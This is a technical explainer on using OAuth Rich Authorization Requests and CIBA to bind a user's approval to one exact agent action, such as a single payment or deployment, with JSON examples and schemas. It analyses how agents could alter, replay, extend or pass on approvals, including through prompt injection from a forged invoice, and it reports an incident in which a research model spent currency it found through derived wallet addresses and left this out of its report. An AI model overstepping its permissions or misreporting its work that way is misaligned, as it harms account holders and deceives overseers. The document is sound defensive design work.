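# Binding a user's approval to one agent action with OAuth Rich Authorization Requests and CIBA

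## Approvals, access tokens and the agent that holds them

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework that lets a person give an application limited access to their account at another service without sharing their password. Two later standards extend it to cases where the user is approving a single consequential action. Rich Authorization Requests, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in May 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an application include in its request a structured description of the specific action, such as paying a stated sum to a stated account. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets the user approve a request on a phone while the software that made it runs elsewhere.

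The application making the request may now be an agent, meaning software that is driven by a language model and calls services on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay EUR 123.50 to Merchant A, whose account has the IBAN (international bank account number) DE02100100109307118603. The payment details come from an example in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell. She approves the payment, and the agent then holds a credential that the bank will accept. What else could the agent do with that credential, and which component would stop it?

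### One request from start to finish

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner is the user. The client is the registered application that asks for access, and the agent either is the client or runs inside it. The authorization server authenticates the user, obtains her approval and issues tokens. The resource server, here the bank's payment API, carries out the action. The bank may run both servers, on one machine or separately.

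With plain OAuth, before either extension, the payment goes like this:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is a string naming a general permission, say "payments".
2. The authorization server authenticates the user and asks her whether she allows the access. Her password never reaches the client.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server records what she has allowed this client to do. That record is the grant. The server then sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived authorization code. (Hardt also uses "authorization grant" for the code itself.)
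4. The client authenticates to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token, the credential for the payment API. It may also receive a refresh token.
5. The client sends the payment order to the resource server together with the access token. The resource server validates the token and makes the payment.
6. When the access token expires, the client can exchange the refresh token for a new one without asking the user again.

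Hardt recommends that an authorization code last at most ten minutes and forbids the client to use it more than once. If a code is reused, the authorization server must refuse it and should revoke any tokens already issued from it. An access token grants particular scopes for a particular duration, 3,600 seconds in Hardt's example, and the framework does not limit how many payments a client can make with it in that time. A client can use a refresh token only to get access tokens of the same or narrower scope, but a new "payments" token is still as broad as the old one.

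Hardt also leaves the interaction between the authorization server and the resource server outside the specification. The 2012 text therefore gives the payment API no standard way to get the details the user read when she consented.

### What a scope leaves out

The scope parameter is a list of space-separated strings that the authorization server defines. Their order has no meaning, and each one adds to the access requested. Lodderstedt and colleagues consider this sufficient for a request such as read access to a profile, but not for "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A".

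Hardt's grammar would permit a bank to define a scope such as pay:45:EUR:MerchantA, but this wouldn't help much. The bank would need a new string for every combination of sum and payee, each client would have to build the string in that bank's private notation, and general-purpose OAuth software would treat it as an opaque label. A client also can't write the scope directly in JSON, a common text format for named fields and their values, because JSON needs double quotation marks, which the scope grammar excludes.

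*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of operators and operands. A scope specifies the operator, TRANSFER, but not the operands, $100 and Bob. A bank that relies on scopes therefore isn't told the amount, the payee or that the user wanted only one transfer. The researchers simulated calls that kept the operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and every such call passed the scope check. Scope checks don't examine operands, so this result confirms that they give no protection against such changes, but it doesn't measure how often agents make them.

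Sharma and colleagues doubt that RFC 9396 fully solves this for agents. Every value has to be concrete at the time of approval, but if the task is to pay a quarter of the user's bank balance, the amount isn't known until the agent looks up the balance. The payment to Merchant A avoids this problem because the user knows the amount and the account in advance.

A simpler remedy, telling the agent what it may spend, works only as long as the model follows the limit and nobody manipulates the model. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider a software travel agent with the user's card details and a budget in its prompt. They prefer spending limits that the booking service can enforce. Even an enforced limit is weaker than approval of one payment. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a $500 cap does not mean that an agent may pay $499 when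 its user asked for $100.

### From open banking and remote signing to RFC 9396

Banks had this problem before agents did, with open banking, which lets another company's app start a payment from a customer's account through the bank's API once the customer consents. European rules for remote payments require more than general consent. Under a requirement called dynamic linking, summarised in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must correspond to both, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

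Similarly, in remote signing, a provider signs documents electronically at the user's instruction. Her authorization has to identify the document, typically by its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), because a scope called "sign" would not specify which document she meant.

Torsten Lodderstedt, later the first author of RFC 9396, argued for a new mechanism in the article *Transaction Authorization or why we need to re-think OAuth scopes*, which he announced on the OAuth mailing list on 20 April 2019. Pedro Igor replied with a proposal that the resource server inform the authorization server how to grant access, so that the client would not need to understand the details. Lodderstedt answered that a user might authorize the signing of several documents at once, while the client's first call to the signing service might contain the hash of only one. An authorization server working from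 that call would lack the information needed for the user's approval.

Another objection, made by Sakimura (2019) in *Comments back to “Transaction Authorization”*, was that the mechanism already existed in OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth that he had helped to write. Because OAuth defined scopes as plain strings, the OpenID Connect working group had decided against structured scopes and added a separate JSON parameter called "claims". Sakimura showed that this parameter could express a payment of EUR 123.50.

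Lodderstedt replied that the claims parameter was meant for requesting information about a user. Using it also switched on OpenID Connect, which obliges the authorization server to issue a token containing a user identifier, and a bank might not want to assert one. Sakimura answered that the identifier could be a throwaway value, and that somebody has to be able to trace a disputed transaction back to the person who authorized it.

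Sakimura seems right that structured requests were not a new idea. Lodderstedt's proposal added a way to make them without a login protocol. It also gave each object a type, so that the authorization server could send payments to one software module and signatures to another. His example combined a "Mobile Subscription Contract" for signing with a payment of EUR 123.50 to the same IBAN that RFC 9396 later used. By September 2019, an IETF draft by Lodderstedt (2019) had given the parameter its present name, authorization_details, and the RFC followed in May 2023.

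### Between the approval and the payment

None of this work was about agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that OAuth assumes a person consents on the spot and that delegation takes a single step, from client to service. Agents often act long after contact with the user and call several services in one task. With an hour-long access token and a refresh token, the agent may send the payment order long after the user has put her phone away.

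A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it had not. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the agent version as a change to the environment between two successive actions of an agent, when the later action depends on what the earlier one found. They labelled 56 of 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, as vulnerable in principle. This is a fairly generous count of opportunities, since it includes any task where a later step assumes that something read earlier has stayed the same. The interval they measured between vulnerable calls in a simulated Slack workspace averaged 1.7 seconds, and waiting for someone to pick up a phone will usually take much longer.

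In the case of Merchant A, either the payment order or the circumstances can change during the wait. The agent may reread its email, find what looks like a corrected invoice with another IBAN, and send an order that the user never approved. Or the order may stay the same, but the merchant may run out of the goods. A bank that compares the order with the approval can detect the changed IBAN but not the missing goods, so an approval can bind the agent to the right details of a payment that the user no longer wants.

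Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval that protects an agent's action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. They audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks in which agents run, and could measure the second condition in eight. In four of those eight, the action could still change after the approval.

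### Four kinds of misuse

An agent that holds an approval for the payment to Merchant A can misuse it in four ways:

- Altering the approved action. The agent pays EUR 1,235.00, or pays EUR 123.50 into another account.
- Repeating it. The agent sends the same order twice, and every field in the second order matches what the user approved.
- Adding another action. The approved payment goes through correctly, and the agent then uses the same access token to pay someone else or to read the account history.
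- Passing the approval to another party. The agent gives its token to a sub-agent or an outside program, or lets it leak, and someone other than the approved client makes the payment.

Kodathala and colleagues use "substitution" for altering and "replay" for repeating, and their replay includes using an approval in a different session.

The four need separate treatment because a defence against one may not stop another. Comparing the amount and payee will catch an altered order but not a repeated one. Repetition is also the most likely to happen by accident. For example, the bank makes the payment, its response gets lost on the network, and the agent tries again. Passing on can leave the payment itself correct, and it is easy with ordinary OAuth credentials because access tokens are typically bearer tokens, which, as Sharma and colleagues note, work for anyone who has them.

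The cause may be an error, such as a hallucinated call. It may be prompt injection, where the model follows instructions placed in its input, for example in an email. Or the model may exceed its instructions to finish its task. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a case of this last kind that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 26 June an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed test currency for Sepolia, a trial network for Ethereum software, and could not get any from the usual free sources. It wrote a script that derived 362 addresses from publicly known recovery phrases, found an account with enough currency and spent it. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the money was effectively abandoned. Its final report left out where the money had come from, and OpenAI discovered the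 incident only on 25 September. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) gives a matching account and adds that the model reasoned that someone would probably steal the funds anyway.

The case is evidence against relying on the agent's own restraint. It does not test RFC 9396 or CIBA, because the currency had no real value and neither report describes an OAuth approval. The model considered whether it had permission and concluded that it did, and a user who read only its final report would not have found out. An altered order likewise reaches the bank's payment API in the same form whether a mistake, a malicious email or the model's own reasoning produced it, so the check that refuses the order has to work in all three cases.

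## Writing the action into the authorization request

A bank can refuse an altered payment order only if the approval states what the user approved. With RFC 9396, that statement begins as the value of authorization_details, a JSON array that the client includes in its request. For the payment to Merchant A, the array could hold this one object:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://bank.example/types/single-payment-v1",
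    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" },
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "creditorName": "Merchant A",
    "reference": "Invoice 2041"
  }
]
```

The type name, web addresses and invoice number are made up. "OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (Lodderstedt et al.) requires only the type field. The other fields and their meanings depend on the type. The RFC contains example types but no ready-to-use payment type, so the operators of the authorization server and the payment API have to define one. A careless definition can comply with the RFC and still remove much of the protection.

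### Choosing the fields

The value of `type` is an identifier that servers compare character by character, as they do every other string in the array. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend values that developers can copy without ambiguity, such as plain ASCII, because different Unicode characters can look the same on screen. For a type that several organisations will use, they recommend a web address that the designer controls, so that two designers don't pick the same name.

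A one-letter error in a type name can break an authorization request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that authorization servers publish their type definitions as JSON Schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of what a JSON object may contain. It is an individual Internet-Draft and may still change. Its example for HelseID, a login service in the Norwegian health sector, lists a type named helseid_authorization, but the schema accepts only objects whose type is helseid_autorization, so no object can satisfy both.

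It also makes sense to put a version number in the identifier, as in the example above. Zehavi's proposal has a separate version field, but it is informational, so a client and a server can't use it to agree on which definition applies.

Lodderstedt and colleagues define five further fields that any type may reuse:

- locations: where the client will use the permission, normally the address of a resource server.
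- actions: what the client may do there, such as initiate a payment.
- datatypes: the kinds of data it may handle, such as contacts or photos.
- identifier: one specific resource, such as an account or a patient record.
- privileges: levels of privilege, such as "admin".

An authorization details type for a single payment needs the `locations` and `actions` fields but can omit `datatypes`, `identifier` and `privileges`. Of these three, `privileges` would be the riskiest to include. In one of the RFC's examples, the privilege "admin" lets the client perform any function on the API's resources.

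The RFC's payment example lists the actions initiate, status and cancel. An agent that only has to pay doesn't need cancel, which might let it withdraw a payment that the merchant is relying on. Status is worth keeping because, if the bank's response gets lost, the agent can check whether the payment went through instead of sending the order again. The type definition should limit status to the payment described in the same object, because otherwise a developer could read status as permission to look up any payment.

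### Values within one object multiply

When an object lists several values in several of the common fields, the client gets every combination of them. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an API holds a customer's contacts and photos. Suppose a client needs to read the contacts and write the photos. If the developer puts both actions and both data types into one object, the client gets four permissions, two of which nobody intended. If the developer writes two objects, one with "read" and "contacts" and the other with "write" and "photos", the client gets only the two it needs.

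| Request | Contacts | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| One object | read, write | read, write |
| Two objects | read | write |

A second address under locations would double the four permissions to eight. Permissions from separate objects add up and do not multiply.

This rule covers the common fields. For API-specific fields, such as instructedAmount, the type definition has to supply the rule, and it should avoid lists. If a payment type accepted a list of amounts and a list of payees, a request meant to cover EUR 20 for one merchant and EUR 900 for another might also permit EUR 900 for the first merchant. The single-payment type should therefore accept exactly one amount and one account.

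An agent could also add a whole object that the user never asked for. Lodderstedt and colleagues show a request that combines a payment with access to account balances and transactions, and the resulting token would allow both. To prevent this, the authorization server can restrict the types that each client may request. A client allowed only single-payment-v1 can't request the account history, but it can still add a second payment. A schema in Zehavi's format doesn't prevent this either, because it describes one object and not the length of the array. The server needs a separate rule limiting each request to one payment.

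### What a missing field leaves to the agent

The payment API requires an amount and a payee, so if the user's approval omits either, the agent can fill it in later.

| Missing from the approval | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|
| Amount | Any sum that the account and the bank's own limits allow |
| Currency | 123.50 in another currency, such as pounds instead of euros |
| Payee's account | Who receives the money, even if the approval names Merchant A |
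| Reference | Which bill the payment settles |

The payee's name can't replace the account number, because the format doesn't tie a name to an account. In the RFC's examples, the same IBAN appears with the name "Merchant A" in one and "Merchant123" in another.

The reference can change the effect of a payment. An electricity company, for example, may collect all its customers' payments in one account and use the reference to identify whose bill is being paid. If the user's approval doesn't cover the reference, an agent could send the approved amount to the approved account but pay a stranger's bill. Approving the reference doesn't prevent the same payment from being made twice, so the bank also has to record that it has already made the payment.

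Another example in the RFC permits a client to withdraw US dollars from a named account but gives no amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues call the API fictitious and use it only to illustrate the syntax, but a real approval written this way would let the client choose the amount. If the payment API accepts scheduled payments, the type should also have a field for the execution date.

The type should allow only one way of writing each value. "123.5" and "123.50" are the same number but different strings, and the RFC rules out normalization when a server compares strings. Zehavi's payment schema accepts both. If the user approves one and the agent later sends the other, a strict comparison rejects a correct payment, and the bank's developers may be tempted to loosen the comparison. A safer type requires two decimal places for euro amounts, and capitals without spaces for IBANs.

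### When the authorization server must refuse

Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to stop and return the error invalid_authorization_details if any of five conditions holds. For the single-payment type, they would apply like this:

- The server doesn't know the type. The client asks for single-payment-v2, which the bank hasn't introduced.
- The object contains a field that the type doesn't define, such as "priority".
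- A field has the wrong data type. The amount is the number 123.5 instead of a string.
- A field has an invalid value, such as "EURO" for the currency.
- A required field is missing, such as creditorAccount.

All except the unknown type depend on how strictly the definition describes the fields. If the definition makes the amount optional, a request without one is valid and the server has no reason to refuse it.

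Zehavi's payment schema can let a misnamed field pass validation. It requires a type, an amount with its currency, and the payee's IBAN, but the reference, named remittance_information, is optional. The schema also lacks the setting "additionalProperties": false, so JSON Schema permits fields that the schema doesn't mention. If a developer copies the field name remittanceInformationUnstructured from the RFC's payment example, the validator accepts the unfamiliar field and doesn't report remittance_information as missing. The request appears to fix the reference, but both servers may fail to recognize the field as one they should check.

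Adding the setting closes this gap if the designer also adds it to nested objects such as the payee's account. The server would then reject Zehavi's own sample request, which contains a creditor_name, a bank identifier and several other fields that the schema doesn't list. The schema and sample request are illustrations, and an authorization server could check for unknown fields in separate code. But a bank that copied the schema unchanged and relied on an ordinary validator would not meet the RFC's condition on unknown fields.

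The RFC's examples also contain mistakes. In the remote signing example, the JSON field is called hashAlgorithmOID, but the explanation below calls it hashAlgorithm. A client written from the explanation would send a field that a strict server has to refuse. Refusing the field is better than accepting it, because the developer finds out about the mistake immediately.

However strict the schema, it checks only the form of a request. An attacker's IBAN has the same form as Merchant A's.

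### A broad scope beside the details

OAuth lets a client send a scope along with the object, and that scope can make even a well-designed object pointless. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) requires the scope "openid" in every CIBA authentication request. That scope concerns the user's login and gives no power over payments, but the client may add other scopes. An agent could therefore ask for "openid payments" alongside the details for EUR 123.50.

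According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, scope and authorization_details carry independent requirements. The authorization server must process both, show the user the merged set and associate both with the tokens it issues. How the two combine depends on the API. One bank's payment API might allow only the payment described in authorization_details, while another's might check only for the "payments" scope and accept any order.

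The risk is greatest when a bank is moving from scopes to details. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow the combination partly so that existing applications can migrate step by step, and an old scope check may remain in the API's code during that time. They recommend that each API use only one of the two forms. For the payment to Merchant A, the bank should make its payment API ignore the "payments" scope and prevent the agent's client from requesting it. OAuth's separate `resource` parameter names the server where a scope applies but has no effect on the details, so narrowing them to one server requires putting its address in their `locations` field.

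The CIBA specification requires the server to ignore request parameters it doesn't recognise. A server without support for RFC 9396 would therefore drop authorization_details, ask the user to approve the scopes and issue a token. That approval would be broader than the client asked for, whereas a server that supports the RFC would return an error for a type it doesn't recognise. The client can check in advance whether the server's published metadata lists the type under authorization_details_types_supported. It can also check afterwards, since a server that supports the RFC must return the granted details with the token. But the agent may be at fault, so the payment API shouldn't rely on the client's checks and should refuse any token that comes without details.

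### Data that the server adds

The agent can leave some values for the user to decide. It knows which merchant to pay, but it does not need to know which of the user's accounts the money will come from. She can choose the account during the approval, and the authorization server adds it to the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this enrichment. They also describe a client that asks for access to bank accounts by sending empty lists, which the server fills with the accounts the user selects, and another that asks for a medical record without knowing its number.

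The type definition has to state whether and how the server may enrich the object. For the single payment, a sensible rule is that the server adds the paying account and changes nothing the client supplied. The client may not send the paying account field, so the request schema omits it, and a strict server refuses a request that contains it. Types with lists also need a rule for what a list means if it stays empty. If the server mistakenly skips filling in the list, this does no damage when empty means "no accounts", but it gives the client access to every account when empty means "all accounts".

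After enrichment, the agent may not have all the details of the approval. The authorization server must return the granted details to the client but may omit values from them, for instance to keep an account number private. The payment API should therefore take the paying account from the approval, not from the agent's order. In the RFC's sample token, that account is in a separate field called debtorAccount, outside the authorization_details array, so code that reads only the array would miss it.

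In Zehavi's proposal, the resource server can also supply data before the user approves anything. The agent sends its payment order with an ordinary login token. The payment API refuses the order and returns a ready-made authorization_details object, which the client can pass on to the authorization server without having to learn the format. In Zehavi's example, the payment API also adds an interaction identifier and a risk profile, "B-71". Such values are meant to guide how strongly the authorization server authenticates the user.

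The client carries these values from one server to the other, so an agent could change the risk profile on the way and perhaps obtain a weaker check. Zehavi's security considerations cover caching and confidentiality but not this tampering. A bank could guard against it by having its payment API sign the object, or by having the authorization server use the interaction identifier to fetch the risk profile directly. Neither measure would correct an error in the payment itself, because the amount and payee come from the agent's own order. If the order has a wrong IBAN, the authorization details will be well-formed but contain the same wrong IBAN.

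### Protecting the request on its way

In the ordinary OAuth flow, the request passes through the user's browser in a URL. The user, or malicious software in the browser, could change the payee before the request reaches the authorization server. Where this matters, "OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" requires the client to protect the details against tampering and swapping, and gives two ways to do so.

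One is to keep the details out of the browser. In *OAuth 2.0 Pushed Authorization Requests* (RFC 9126) by Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues (2021), the client authenticates itself and posts the request directly to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The server can then check the request, including the five conditions above, before it involves the user. It returns a request_uri, a reference that nobody can feasibly guess. The client sends only this reference and its own identifier through the browser. The reference is bound to the client that posted the request, typically expires within 5 to 600 seconds, and can be used once, although the server may allow reuse when a user reloads the page.

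An attacker in the browser could still replace one reference with another, perhaps from a different payment by the same client. Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues therefore advise clients to include a value unique to each request. One method is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), in which the client sends the hash of a secret at the start and reveals the secret when it collects the token. If someone has swapped the request, the secret and the hash don't match. The bank should also accept only pushed requests, because otherwise an attacker could discard the reference and write ordinary parameters into the address. The setting that enforces this, require_pushed_authorization_requests, is off by default.

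The other way is to sign the request. In *JWT-Secured Authorization Request* (RFC 9101; Sakimura, Bradley and Jones, 2021), the client puts all the parameters into a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for signed JSON. The authorization server must verify the signature with a key associated with that client. It must then use only the signed parameters, even if the web address contains different ones. Signing protects the request only if the server verifies the signature. Earlier versions of AuthHero, software that implements the standard, read the contents without doing so, which let any caller forge a request, according to its documentation page *JWT-Secured Authorization Request (JAR)*.

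A client can push a signed request, which gives the bank evidence of what the client asked for. In CIBA, the client always posts its request directly to the authorization server, without going through a browser. It can still sign the request, but it must then put every authentication request parameter inside a JWT, along with an expiry time and a unique identifier. In a working discussion titled *CIBA: Signed Authentication Request*, a participant defended this option, arguing that a verifiable record of requests would help resolve disputes.

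Neither method helps if the client composed the wrong request. Suppose the agent reads a forged invoice and copies the attacker's IBAN into creditorAccount. A pushed request delivers that IBAN intact, and a signature proves that the client sent it. The request passes every check described so far, so the user has to notice that the IBAN is wrong.

*Streamlining Plug-and-Charge Authorization for Electric Vehicles with OAuth2 and OIDC* (Primbs, Kern and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in a car. The driver wants to let the car pay for its own charging during a set period, up to a maximum cost per day and in total. She enters these limits on her phone, which passes them to the car over Bluetooth. The car, as the client, sends them to the charging provider's authorization server, which shows her the limits it received so she can check that the car hasn't changed them.

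Primbs and colleagues decided against CIBA partly because, they say, a compromised car could grant itself any scope it liked. This seems overstated, since a CIBA server also has to obtain the user's decision. The client does choose what to ask for, but that is true of their design too. Their formal verification of the protocol assumes that the user's interactions with her phone are secure, so it doesn't show whether drivers would spot a changed limit. Their driver has typed the limits herself and can compare them with the request, but a user who told an agent to "pay Merchant A's invoice" may never have seen the IBAN.

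It would be better if the language model didn't compose the critical fields at all. Sakimura, Bradley and Jones mention that a trusted third party could prepare requests, so that the client can't ask for more than was agreed. For the payment to Merchant A, that third party could be a small conventional program that takes the IBAN from a list of payees the user has confirmed, then builds and signs the request. The bank would have to register the program's key as the client's only signing key and refuse unsigned requests. The agent must not be able to read the key, use it to sign something else, or edit the list.

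### A second type: deploying one build

Payments are fairly easy to describe because banks already identify them by amount, account and reference. For other actions, the designer first has to work out which details identify the action. The RFC's signing example is a good model, since it binds the access token to the documents' hashes as well as to the client and the user.

Suppose an agent prepares software releases for an online shop, and an engineer has to approve each one before it goes live. A release name such as "checkout 4.18" doesn't identify a build reliably, since someone could later attach the name to different code. The build's hash, also called its digest, is reliable. The request could look like this:

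```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://deploy.example/types/production-release-v1",
    "locations": ["https://deploy.example/releases"],
    "actions": ["deploy"],
    "environment": "production",
    "service": "checkout",
    "buildDigest": "9f2c4e7a1b8d3f605c9e2a7b4d1f8e6039a5c7d2b1e4f8a6073c5d9e2b4a1f68",
    "configDigest": "c41d7e90a2b65f380d9e4c7b1a3f6852e7b09c4d5f2a813694ce0b7d3a1f5e28",
    "replacesDigest": "5b8e2f1c7d3a9046b1f7c8e52a6d40930e9c3b7a5d1f8264a7d2e4f6913c5b08"
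  }
]
```

The configDigest field fixes the configuration file. The digest of the build isn't enough on its own, because the same code can behave differently with other settings. For example, a changed configuration might make the checkout service send customers' payments to a different provider. If a release also changes the database, the definition should require the script for that change to be part of the build or the configuration, so that one of the digests covers it.

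The `replacesDigest` field identifies the build that is in production when the agent makes the request. If a colleague installs an urgent fix before the engineer approves, the deployment API detects a different build and rejects the deployment, so the agent can't overwrite the fix. The field also blocks a simple replay of the approval, because the old build is no longer in production after the deployment. But if someone later rolls production back to the old build, the approval matches again, so the API still has to record that it has used the approval.

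This schema enforces the definition:

```json
{
  "$schema": "https://json-schema.org/draft/2020-12/schema",
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["type", "locations", "actions", "environment",
               "service", "buildDigest", "configDigest", "replacesDigest"],
  "properties": {
    "type": { "const": "https://deploy.example/types/production-release-v1" },
    "locations": { "const": ["https://deploy.example/releases"] },
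    "actions": { "const": ["deploy"] },
    "environment": { "const": "production" },
    "service": { "enum": ["checkout", "search"] },
    "buildDigest": { "$ref": "#/$defs/digest" },
    "configDigest": { "$ref": "#/$defs/digest" },
    "replacesDigest": { "$ref": "#/$defs/digest" }
  },
  "$defs": {
    "digest": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{64}$" }
  }
}
```

Every field is required and holds a single value, so the object describes only one combination of values. The server rejects a request that adds "skipTests": true, gives "latest" as the build or leaves out the configuration. As with payments, the server needs a separate rule limiting each request to one such object, and the agent's client should not have a general "deploy" scope.

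An engineer can't judge a release from 64 hexadecimal digits, so the approval screen also needs a readable name. In the RFC's signing example, the client supplies a label next to each digest, but the format doesn't guarantee that they match. An agent could put the name of a harmless release beside the digest of another build. The schema here has no label field, so the authorization server looks up the digest in the company's build records and adds the release name itself, another use of enrichment. The agent must not be able to alter those records either.

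The digests identify exactly which code and settings will go live, but they don't show whether the code is sound. If the agent has written a flaw into the build, the engineer's approval still covers that build.

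## Getting the approval on the user's phone

Once the client has a complete authorization_details object, it needs the user's decision. An agent working in the background may have no browser to redirect to the bank, since the user may have closed her laptop. CIBA lets the bank ask for her decision on her phone instead.

Fernandez and colleagues call the phone the authentication device. The consumption device is the one through which the user deals with the client, and she doesn't have to control it. Their examples are a call centre, a bank branch and a shop's payment terminal. In all three, the customer is present and expects a prompt, but a user whose agent reaches the payment step at three in the morning isn't expecting one.

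### The request

To pay Merchant A, the client posts this to the bank's backchannel authentication endpoint:

```http
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.bank.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid
&id_token_hint=eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9.eyJzdWIi...
&requested_expiry=300
&binding_message=K7QF
&authorization_details=[
  {
    "type": "https://bank.example/types/single-payment-v1",
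    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" },
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "creditorName": "Merchant A",
    "reference": "Invoice 2041"
  }
]
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
&client_assertion=eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9.eyJpc3Mi...
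```

The tokens here are shortened, and the client has to remove the line breaks and percent-encode the values before sending the request. CIBA lets extensions add parameters to this request, and section 3 of RFC 9396 lists CIBA requests among those in which a client may use authorization_details.

The last two parameters authenticate the client, which signs a short JWT with its private key. Fernandez and colleagues recommend public-key methods like this one over shared secrets.

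The id_token_hint identifies the user whose approval the bank must request. The bank has no browser session with her, so the request must contain exactly one hint that identifies her. The client can send a login_hint, such as an email address or phone number; a login_hint_token, whose format each deployment defines; or an id_token_hint, which is an ID token that the bank issued at an earlier login. The ID token suits an agent best. The bank can check that it issued the token to this client, and it should accept the token for a reasonable period after it expires. Conventional software can store the token, so the language model never has to identify the approver.

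The client uses requested_expiry to request a five-minute expiry, though the bank may choose another period. The binding_message is a short code that the user compares on two screens.

If the request is valid, the bank answers at once, before the user has done anything:

```json
{
  "auth_req_id": "1c266114-a1be-4252-8ad1-04986c5b9ac1",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The `auth_req_id` identifies this one request and must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess it. Its lifetime, `expires_in`, starts when the bank receives the request. The `interval` is the minimum number of seconds the client must wait between checks for the result.

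The bank can also refuse at this stage by returning an access_denied error. This reflects the bank's own policy, because the user hasn't seen anything yet. A bank could use the error to turn down large payments from clients it knows to be agents without disturbing the user.

### The decision and the token

The bank now authenticates the user on her phone and must also get her decision on the request. A fingerprint that only unlocks the banking app therefore doesn't count as approval of the payment. CIBA leaves the design of this step to the bank.

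To collect the result, the client authenticates again at the token endpoint and sends the auth_req_id. The server has to check that it issued the identifier to this client, so a different client that finds it in a log can't collect the tokens. Until the user approves, the client gets an error:

| Error | Meaning | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| authorization_pending | The user hasn't decided | Wait for the interval, then ask again |
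| slow_down | The user hasn't decided, and the client asks too often | Add at least five seconds to the interval |
| access_denied | The user refused | Stop |
| expired_token | The auth_req_id ran out | Make a new request if the user still wants the payment |
| invalid_grant | The auth_req_id is invalid or belongs to another client | Stop and look for a fault |

If the user refuses, an agent built to retry until its task succeeds may respond to the access_denied error by requesting approval for the same payment again. CIBA doesn't forbid this, so the software around the model should record the refusal and block further requests for that invoice until the user asks for one.

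If she approves, the client receives an access token, an ID token and possibly a refresh token.

### Poll, ping and push

A client registers for one of three ways to get the result.

| | Poll | Ping | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client learns of the decision | It keeps asking the token endpoint | The bank calls the client's web address | The bank calls the client's web address |
| How it gets the tokens | It authenticates and collects them | It authenticates and collects them | The bank's call contains them |
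| If the bank's message gets lost | The client asks again | The client can poll instead | The client can't fetch the tokens |

Polling is the simplest mode for an agent that runs on a laptop or behind a firewall, since the bank never has to connect to it. If the request expires after five minutes and the client polls every five seconds, it polls up to 60 times. The bank can cut this to about ten by long polling, holding each poll open for up to 30 seconds. The client must not send overlapping polls for the same auth_req_id, so if an agent has several parallel workers, only one should poll.

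Ping is probably the better choice for a server-based agent that may wait a long time. The agent can shut down while the user decides, and the bank's call starts it again. That call contains only the auth_req_id and a secret that the client put in its original request and has to check. The bank doesn't have to call when a request expires, so the client also needs a timer.

Push has a serious weakness for long-running agents because push clients aren't allowed to use CIBA's token request. If the agent's server is restarting when the bank delivers the tokens, the client can't ask for them afterwards. Fernandez and colleagues don't define how the bank should respond to a failed delivery, so the user may have approved a payment that the client can no longer make. Push also skips the client authentication that normally happens just before the bank hands over tokens. To compensate, the bank must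 put hashes of the tokens in the signed ID token, and the client must verify them. The bank can also bind the access token to the key that the client presented with its first request.

### When the server drops the payment details

A CIBA server ignores parameters it doesn't recognise, so a server that doesn't support RFC 9396 would accept the request for Merchant A but ignore the payment details in it. How much harm this causes depends on the request's scope.

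With `scope=openid`, as above, the phone shows a login prompt and the agent's order later fails, which is annoying but safe. If the request instead uses `scope=openid payments`, the agent can end up with a token for any payment.

The first answer from the bank doesn't reveal the problem, because it contains the same fields in either case. The token response does. A server that processed the details returns them:

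```json
{
  "access_token": "G5kXH2wHvUra0sHlDy1iTkDJgsgUO1bN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 120,
  "id_token": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9...",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://bank.example/types/single-payment-v1",
      "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
      "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
      "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" },
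      "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
      "creditorName": "Merchant A",
      "reference": "Invoice 2041"
    }
  ]
}
```

A server that dropped them returns something like this:

```json
{
  "access_token": "G5kXH2wHvUra0sHlDy1iTkDJgsgUO1bN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 120,
  "scope": "openid payments",
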